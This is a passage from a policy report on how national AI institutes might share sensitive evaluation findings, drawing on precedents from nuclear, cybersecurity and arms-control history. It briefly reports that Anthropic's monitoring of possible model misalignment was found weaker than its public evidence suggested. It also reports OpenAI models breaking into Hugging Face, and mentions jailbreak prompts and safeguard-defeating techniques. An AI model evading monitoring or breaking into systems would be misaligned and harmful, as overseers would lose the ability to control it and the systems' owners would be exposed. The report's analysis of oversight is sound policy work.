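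Neither reform would give the panel better evidence. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a cheap option, in which national governments collect most of the data and the UN compiles it and asks follow-up questions, as the World Health Organization does for epidemics. AI institutes could do much of the collecting. But some of their most useful results concern unreleased models or weaknesses that a criminal could exploit, and the institutes can't simply send those results to a panel that publishes what it learns.

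## Sharing findings that are secret or commercially sensitive

An AI institute often has the most reason to withhold the findings that would help other institutes most. Suppose testers discover a series of prompts that gets a new model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Other institutes could use the prompts to check other models for the same weakness, but a criminal could use them to get the instructions. The full report may also reveal how the developer trains its models, which competitors would like to know. And if the developer is a source of national pride, the government may not want foreign officials to read about the failure.

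These worries call for different precautions. A set of prompts loses most of its danger once the developer blocks it, while a training secret may stay valuable for a year or more. Avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, but a government can easily present it as a security concern. Nuclear operators and computer security teams have both shared awkward findings for decades, though the two groups protect those findings in quite different ways.

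### Nuclear operators review one another

The companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Membership is voluntary, but WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, told Nuclear Engineering International that every commercial operator belongs. Members send one another reports of things that went wrong and review one another's plants, but WANO is not a regulator.

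For each review, WANO assembles a team from other companies' plants. Rosatom Newsletter's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* describes a two-week visit to a Russian plant by 27 experts from ten countries, including Brazil, Iran and Ukraine. Reviewers read the plant's documents beforehand. On site they watch operators and maintenance crews, interview staff, and compare what they see with WANO's written standards. Their report lists strengths and areas for improvement, and the plant's managers draw up a plan to fix the problems. WANO now aims for a full review every four years, with a follow-up visit after two. Before the Fukushima accident, it aimed for one review every six years.

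WANO also gives each plant a numerical rating that compares its safety with the rest of the industry's. The rating is confidential, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), and so is the report. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, a WANO representative argued that confidentiality lets reviewers be "far more aggressive and forthright in what we write". The representative contrasted this with the IAEA, which they said has to publish what its safety teams find, though in practice the IAEA releases those reports after 90 days unless the host government objects. The argument is convincing up to a point, because a manager who expects the report to be published will show reviewers less and dispute more of the wording.

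WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from the other members. At its general meetings, chief executives see how one another's companies perform. They have reason to care, because an accident at one company's plant can close another's. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany permanently shut eight of its own reactors.

This pressure can act slowly. INPO, the American operators' association, is older than WANO and works in much the same way. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's reviewers had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed until 1987, when the federal regulator found operators asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and two top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a regulator had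 acted.

People living near Peach Bottom could not have read INPO's warnings. Critical Mass Energy Project, an American campaign group, sued for access to INPO reports that the regulator held. In 1992 an appeals court allowed the regulator to keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. The ruling protected the flow of information to the regulator, but it left the public unable to check the industry's claim that its reviews were tough.

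AI companies would find the WANO model hard to copy because they compete directly. A French nuclear plant loses almost nothing by showing a Brazilian engineer how it maintains its pumps. But an AI developer could lose its lead if it showed a rival its training methods. AI institutes could review one another more easily because they do not compete for customers. A visiting team could watch an institute run a test and tell its director frankly what was wrong, without seeing anything the developer wanted to hide from competitors.

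### Security teams label their messages

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) links more than 700 teams that deal with computer break-ins. They work for governments, companies and universities in over 100 countries. When one team discovers an attack, it needs to warn others without alerting the attacker, so it has to be fairly sure who will read the warning.

FIRST admits new teams largely on the recommendation of existing members. Two members must sponsor an applicant, and at least one of them visits to check how the team works. The sponsors look at whom the team serves, how it stores sensitive information, and whether it can exchange encrypted messages. FIRST's board then decides whether to admit the team. Sponsors have a reason to check properly because they risk their own reputations if they vouch for a careless team.

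Within FIRST, the sender of a message decides how widely it may be shared, using a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol, so membership alone does not entitle a team to every secret. A British government security centre devised the labels in the early 2000s, and FIRST now maintains the standard.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting |
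| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to pass a message further has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force and do not override freedom-of-information laws. A team that ignores them mainly risks being left out next time. That risk is a strong deterrent for a team that depends on warnings every week, but it does little to stop someone who wants to leak one very valuable secret.

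An AI institute could use these labels almost unchanged. It might give the nerve-agent prompts to the developer under Red, send partner institutes a description of the weakness under Amber+Strict, and publish a short account once the developer had fixed the model.

Security teams usually keep a flaw secret only until there is a fix, and even this is hard when many organisations are involved. In June 2017 Google researchers told chip makers about serious flaws in most modern processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre. The companies worked on repairs for seven months and planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out part of the secret about a week early. The US government's response team learned of the flaws from the news, because Intel had told customers but not the government.

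An AI developer can block harmful prompts on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so there may be no fix to wait for. If an institute finds that such a model can help design a pathogen, hospitals and DNA suppliers need a warning to prepare, yet publishing one would also show attackers which model to get. A label lets the institute warn selected defenders first, but the institute must still decide when to tell everyone else.

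### What Britain and America should share

The British and American AI institutes have the most secrets to protect, because they test unreleased models from leading developers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the two to decide what to tell the rest of the international network of AI institutes.

Thurnherr expects sharing to help the two institutes as well as their partners. If members agree on how to test models, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. By sharing, Britain and America would also show that they take their responsibility for global risks seriously. Both institutes are short of staff, so they would benefit if partners could take on some of the research.

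The main risk is that companies stop cooperating. An institute that can't legally demand information may lose its access if a developer's secrets reach a foreign competitor through the network. Leaks could also help hostile states and criminals, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of the network's ten members had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

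Thurnherr therefore asks whether a piece of information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both is clearly no, the institutes should share it by default. If the risk is clearly high, they should keep it from the network, though they might still tell a trusted ally. They should decide uncertain cases one at a time.

| Tier | What it contains |
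|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust": keep from the network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of break-ins at AI companies |

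Detailed test methods belong in the middle tier because a tester has to draw a dangerous ability out of a model to measure it, and an attacker can follow the same instructions. Research that makes a model safer may make it more reliable too, and so more capable. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could lead every institute to use the same methods and miss the same problems.

The weakest part of the scheme is its timing. A result moves from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" on the day a company releases the model, so partner governments would learn about a danger only after their citizens could use the model, when it is too late to ask the company to wait. A reasonable compromise might be for the British institute to tell its partners before release that a model had crossed an agreed danger level, without saying how it found out, and to share the details later.

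Thurnherr expects the tiers to change. Companies' goodwill would matter less if Britain or America gave its institute the power to demand information. Each category is also broad enough to contain both harmless and dangerous items. For example, a forecast that models will improve at chemistry is much less sensitive than a forecast of when they will be able to design a particular weapon.

### Canada's case for openness

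In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* started from the opposite presumption, that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can. They should always state why they ran a test, how they measured the result, which version of the model they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflict of interest. Without these details, other evaluators cannot repeat a test or judge whether it applies to their situation.

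Britain's institute summarised this as "a case for maximum transparency" in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the Canadians also want substantial exceptions, under what they call selective disclosure. They say evaluators should withhold questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and keep techniques for defeating a model's safeguards from the public. Evaluators should also hold back a large share of their test questions, since developers may otherwise train new models on them.

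An evaluator can say a good deal about material it withholds. For a set of questions on pathogens, for example, it can explain how specialists wrote and checked them, describe the range of subjects and add a few invented, harmless examples. Readers could then judge whether the test was sensible without learning how to make anything dangerous.

Thurnherr sorts information mainly by risk, whereas the Canadian institute also sorts it by audience. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments may get sensitive details under controls, and the developer gets the full list of weaknesses so that it can fix them. The institute counts the network's members among the trusted bodies and would send them methods for defeating safeguards, while Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share such methods. Their positions may partly reflect their countries' interests,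 since the leading developers are mostly American and Canada would probably receive more of these secrets than it sent.

The Canadian approach is better for a network's ordinary work, because members need to know each other's methods to compare results. But it needs something like FIRST's admission checks, since a well-intentioned institute may still store a weapons dataset on a badly protected server.

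### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's reviewers read the internal version, which contained material Anthropic left out of the public one.

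Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Non-public examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public version could have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason, and might have kept trusting the monitoring as models became more capable.

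Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Even an unused veto weakens a review's credibility, because the public would not normally hear about a review the company had blocked.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and gave up its veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It kept the right to redact confidential information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

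Three weeks later METR published its first findings under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had much better access than before, but readers could check much less of what it relied on. The subject partly explains this, since details of a company's research methods are more valuable to competitors than details of its monitoring failures.

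Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was not false, but it made the speed-up sound smaller than it was. In a companion review of the report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

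### What outsiders can check

On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report, because the redacted material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

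That reason for secrecy is partly about safety, if one thinks AI companies are already moving too fast, and partly about protecting a commercial lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction. METR could at least say that material was missing and describe in general terms what it concerned. In an earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. A network could require such a statement in every report with almost no extra work. Readers still could not check the evidence, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

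Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusting evaluators is enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator cannot certify that a company passed an accepted test. Researchers need to see the evidence to develop good tests. WANO's reviewers, by contrast, apply standards that the industry has refined for decades, and outsiders have other signs of how well a plant runs, such as regulators' inspections and unplanned shutdowns.

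Public experience can play a similar role for AI once a model is in use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model that a company uses only internally has no such record, so outsiders have to rely more on private evidence to judge its risk.

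Having two AI institutes from different countries examine the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether they reached the same conclusion would help more than another promise of independence. The OPCW does something similar when it has at least two laboratories analyse a sample. The company would have to agree, unless a law required it to share the evidence, and the evidence could then leak from either institute. The institutes could reduce that risk by reading the evidence at the company's offices and taking no copies.

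Redactions could also expire. By the end of 2027, evidence about how a company trained its July 2026 models will probably be worth much less to competitors, but researchers could still use it to check whether METR had judged correctly. Evaluators would know that others would eventually check their work, and a company that wanted to keep old evidence secret would have to explain what a competitor could still gain from it. The evidence would, however, come out too late to help a government decide about a model today.

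## Bringing rival powers into the same network

Two AI institutes from friendly countries can check the same secret evidence fairly easily. This would be much harder for institutes from the United States and China, which together hold about nine-tenths of the computing power that a verification agency would want to monitor. Governments have tried to get assessors from hostile states to work together since 1946. The first attempt failed, and it demanded more than any later one. Later attempts began with smaller demands, and several worked.

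### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a US State Department advisory group that took many of its ideas from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspection alone could not stop countries from building atomic bombs. If governments owned uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for. The group therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, from mining to enrichment. Any plant that a government ran for itself would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

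President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added penalties. On 14 June he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for making bombs. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the few it had, but only once the control system was working, and Baruch gave no date for that.

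Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then settle the details of control. The Soviet Union had several objections to the American plan. Foreign officials would manage mines and plants in a closed country, under an authority in which America's friends would have a majority. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection at the UN, where it lost most votes. And even if the Americans destroyed their bombs, they would still know how to make them. On 1 July, with the talks barely under way, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini, in the Pacific.

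The commission's scientists came closer to agreement than its diplomats did. That autumn, a committee with a Soviet member unanimously found no reason in the available scientific facts to think control was technically impossible. On 30 December, five days after Soviet physicists started their first reactor, the full commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

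Historians still disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks an agreement required, and that the American plan left most of those risks to the Soviet side. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, describes how Stalin made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, months before anyone had drafted the plan. If Holloway is right about Stalin's determination, dropping the clause on the veto would probably not have secured an agreement.

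Whatever Stalin intended, the Baruch Plan required the weaker power to accept inspection first and trust the stronger one to disarm later. A proposal that China register all its chips now in exchange for access to American models later would have the same defect.

### A shared institute near Vienna

President Johnson suggested in 1966 that American and Soviet scientists should study problems common to all industrial societies. After six years of negotiations, representatives of 12 countries signed the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in October 1972. The institute was based in Laxenburg, near Vienna. Systems analysts build mathematical models of problems with many interacting parts, such as a continent's energy supply.

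IIASA's members were scientific academies and similar organisations, not governments. This allowed East German scientists to join before the United States recognised their country, and it meant that researchers did not formally speak for a state. The American and Soviet academies paid equal shares. Howard Raiffa, an American, was the first director, and Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official, chaired the council. They chose subjects such as energy, water, food and pollution, and avoided weapons and the question of whose economic system was better.

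Some of the joint work was poor. IIASA's largest early project modelled the world's energy supply fifty years ahead. Bill Keepin, who had worked at the institute, and Brian Wynne showed in *Nature* in 1984 that its elaborate models mostly returned the assumptions analysts had put into them. The institute did better with acid rain. Its model calculated how much of each European country's pollution fell on its neighbours and where cuts would do the most good, and negotiators used it for a 1994 agreement on sulphur.

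The Reagan administration saw little value in this kind of contact and worried about Soviet spying. It stopped paying, and the US National Academy of Sciences left at the end of 1982. Britain's Royal Society left too. But because the institute's members were scientific organizations rather than governments, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, could take over the American membership, and it raised money from donors. From 1984 another American, Thomas Lee, directed the institute.

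A private substitute was possible because nobody needed a government's permission to model acid rain. Universities and nonprofits could maintain some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers in the same way, but they could not share an AI institute's results on an unreleased model.

### Seismologists build the network before the treaty

An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders, much as an earthquake does. Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a worldwide network of about 180 control posts to detect nuclear tests. Their governments then quarrelled for years over inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

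In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic records. The diplomats told the group not to judge whether such a system would be good enough to police a nuclear test ban. This restriction allowed governments that did not want a ban to keep sending seismologists. American, Soviet and British negotiators gave up on a ban in 1980, but the experts kept meeting and ran three large trials.

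| Trial | Scale | What participants exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived, mostly sent over the weather services' network |
| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Full recordings, sent to data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| From 1995 | About 60 countries | Continuous recordings from a core group of stations, sent to one centre near Washington |

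Each trial was more demanding than the last, and the trials exposed faults that would not have been apparent on paper. In 1991, for example, the four centres had to reconcile their separate lists of events, which was slow and awkward, so the next trial used a single centre.

Seismologists also had to learn how to read a rival's explosions. A common formula for tests in hard rock is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

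where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons of TNT. The 4.45 depends on the local geology. Waves from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lost less energy on the way than waves from the American site in Nevada, so the same explosion registered about 0.35 higher. An analyst who applied the Nevada figure to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A test at the 150-kiloton limit, which the two countries had agreed in 1974, would look like one of about 440 kilotons.

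American officials made some allowance for geology, but too little, and in the 1980s they repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The episode is a good argument for working with rivals on method even when no agreement is in sight, because the Americans had suspected cheating on the basis of a wrong constant.

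Negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994 and took less than three years. The negotiators already had a running network, and the third trial became the basis of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. The system is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these facilities are now in place. Of the planned stations, 170 are seismic, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also detect radioactive gas. The United States, Russia and China all host stations.

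The system has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The first, in October 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, which the hard-rock formula converts to about a third of a kiloton. The network was little more than half built at the time, but 22 seismic stations recorded the test. Sixty-one stations recorded the 2009 test, and 94 recorded the 2013 test. The largest, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, or roughly 160 kilotons by the same formula, though the true figure depends on the rock and the depth.

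Seismic waves can show that an explosion happened, but not that it was nuclear. Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with it. The network found no such gas after the 2009 test. If North Korea had denied that test, an on-site inspection would have been the obvious way to settle the matter.

Nobody can order that inspection, because the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The organisation in Vienna sends its data and analyses to member states and leaves them to decide whether a country has tested a bomb, so rivals can use the same records without having to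 endorse the same accusation.

The seismic experts are the most encouraging precedent for AI assessors, but they had twenty years, and they were measuring seismic waves, which no government could keep inside its borders. A closed AI model on a company's servers emits no comparable signal.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil went further by letting each other's inspectors into their nuclear sites. In the 1970s and early 1980s, both had military governments, were secretly learning to enrich uranium, and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Each had reason to wonder what the other was doing, though neither was openly preparing for war with its neighbour.

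Argentina and Brazil began with courtesies. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil's president about its enrichment plant shortly before announcing it publicly. After civilians took power in both countries, the presidents visited each other's sensitive sites. In 1991 the two governments created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which has a small secretariat in Rio de Janeiro and borrows its inspectors from the two countries. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. An inspector who overlooks something therefore puts their own country at risk, which is a much stronger incentive to be thorough than a professional code.

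Later in 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The IAEA draws its own conclusions, so other governments need not worry that the two countries have agreed to cover for each other.

Mutual inspection between Brazil and Argentina did not end secrecy. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its new Resende plant, saying it needed to protect the design, and the IAEA objected. They agreed that inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and valves without a full view of the machines. Neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access.

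The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil had also cooled before ABACC's inspections began. Their civilian presidents wanted to control their own armed forces as well as reassure their neighbour, and neither country had a bomb to give up. ABACC shows that mutual inspection can make an already improving relationship last, but not that it can start the improvement.

The United States and Russia tried mutual inspection while both were heavily armed. Under START, the first of their treaties cutting long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors monitored certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. A joint commission settled disputes privately and by consensus. Wasil and colleagues describe how this system broke down under its successor, New START. Inspections stopped because of the pandemic, and the commission last met in October 2021. Russia formally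 halted inspections in August 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could inspect the other. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Inspections without a third party therefore lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. The IAEA cannot force a country to admit its inspectors either, but it can keep reporting that the country has denied them access, as it has with Iran.

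### China's separate organisation

China attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed the summit's declaration on AI risks, but it is not a member of NAAIMES, the network of AI institutes. Its nearest counterpart to an AI institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links universities, laboratories and think tanks and represents them abroad. A foreign institute that wanted to compare tests with a single Chinese office would have to work out which of these laboratories to approach.

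China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and China launched in Shanghai a year later. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it started with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times counted partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, but the difference may only be whether China itself is counted.

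The organisation offers developing countries a share in AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. This offer is closer to the IAEA's development work than to its inspections, and it does not require a laboratory that tests frontier models. So the organisation does not yet compete with NAAIMES as an assessment network. It could still make a common network harder to build if governments come to see safety testing as the Western project and access to technology as the Chinese one.

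Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that governments must not use safety measures to keep technology from others, Roytburg reports. American export controls give the warning some force, since the United States wants to discuss AI risk with China while restricting the chips China can buy.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments held one round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold another until the autumn of 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). But the Council on Foreign Relations observed that the trade board agreed at the summit seemed designed to leave AI, chips and military technology "outside the room". IIASA's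 founders had also chosen safe subjects in order to avoid sensitive ones.

AI then got a separate channel. Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing next to Trump, talked about keeping AI "always under human control". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that China, in its account of the talks, added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

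In the fact sheet that followed, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, with a session by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

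The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

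On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

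Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the arguments over chips unresolved. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails but lists none.

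Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement extends a November 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

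This promise is worth having, but an assessor can do very little with it. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or approves a list of a thousand in a minute, and a foreign government could not tell the difference from outside. Bessent's reported account of Shenzhen also did not mention the exchange of testing practices he had predicted nine days before. The exchange may have happened quietly, or officials may have put it off. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

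The incident channel so far lacks the detailed arrangements of the Cold War hotline, to which several commentators have compared it. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the cables, equipment and routes, and operators sent test messages every hour. In 1987 the two superpowers added permanently staffed centres for routine notices, and under New START each side had to report specified movements of missiles and bombers in an agreed format. They exchanged more than 25,000 such notices. Without that kind of detail, a channel depends on somebody choosing to answer. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

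### Allies first or rivals first

Most plans for a network of AI institutes start with allies, and Belfield's is the most detailed. Allies can share secret results and detailed test methods with less fear of the consequences, and companies are more likely to cooperate if information about their models' weaknesses goes to London rather than Beijing.

Letting a rival help make the rules is also risky. During the Cold War, the Western allies ran a committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia as a founding member in 1996 and makes decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists. An AI network that gave every member a veto over its test methods would risk the same obstruction, sometimes even from allies.

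One argument for including rivals from the start is that countries that join late distrust what others have settled without them. China had no part in designing the AI institutes' joint tests, so it has little reason to accept a finding that one of its models is dangerous. Soviet seismologists, by contrast, helped to design the trials of the 1980s, and Moscow hosted one of the four data centres in 1991. If Moscow had later complained about the method, it would have been criticising its own work. Rivals also have the most useful information to give each other. If a Chinese model started breaking into foreign computers, an alert from Beijing would be far more useful to Washington than one from Ottawa.

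Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council in September that countries first agree on small things nobody opposes, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the last step. The seismic experts started with the second, by sharing measurements, and left the commitments to diplomats. Their order looks best for AI too, because an alert that a model has "escaped" its developer's control is hard to act on if the two countries use different tests for what an escaped model can do. Agreeing on a test also obliges neither government to accept a limit.

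Allies and rivals do not need to do the same work, so a government can begin with both. Results on unreleased models and methods for defeating safeguards should stay among allies for now. Open-weight models suit work with rivals much better because they spread across borders without permission, as seismic waves do. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest ones. An American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same harmless tasks on one of them and compare results, as national metrology institutes do with a steel weight. They would also need to include an American open model, or the exercise would look like an inspection of China. Both sides would gain something practical. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the safeguards on closed American models kept Hugging Face from using them in its defence, so its engineers used an open model from China.

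A comparison of open AI models would leave out the closed models that governments worry about most, and it would not reveal a secret training run. But it would be more likely than an inspection to continue if diplomatic relations worsened, particularly if universities or academies ran it, as they did at IIASA.

The incident channel could start just as small. In 1984 the seismologists exchanged little more than the arrival times of waves before anyone trusted them with full recordings. American and Chinese officials could send each other one invented incident report with a few agreed fields, such as the model involved, what it did and whether it was still running. Each side could then check how long the other took to reply and whether it had understood. The exercise would cost almost nothing, and officials would learn of a wrong telephone number or a mistranslated term before a real attack.

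## The network of national AI institutes from 2024 to 2026, judged by the same steps

Nine friendly countries and the European Union have already tried the kind of exercise that American and Chinese laboratories could start with. In autumn 2024, three of their AI institutes tested the same open-weight model on the same questions, and their scores on one set differed by more than nine points. The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the closest thing the world has to a working network of AI assessment bodies.

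### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network grew out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU pledged to set up AI safety institutes and link them, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement, but neither became a member. In September the American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed that Kenya would be the last member to join for now, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Membership has not changed since, and the other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

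Members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They wanted a forum to build a shared understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". They chose to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and helping more countries take part. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but left most of the hard decisions for later.

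The launch came with more than $11 million, but none of it was for running the network. In its fact sheet on the launch, NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the money is for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made images that pass for photographs. The United States promised $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. An industry-backed fund and another foundation together added $1.25 million. The total is $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money.

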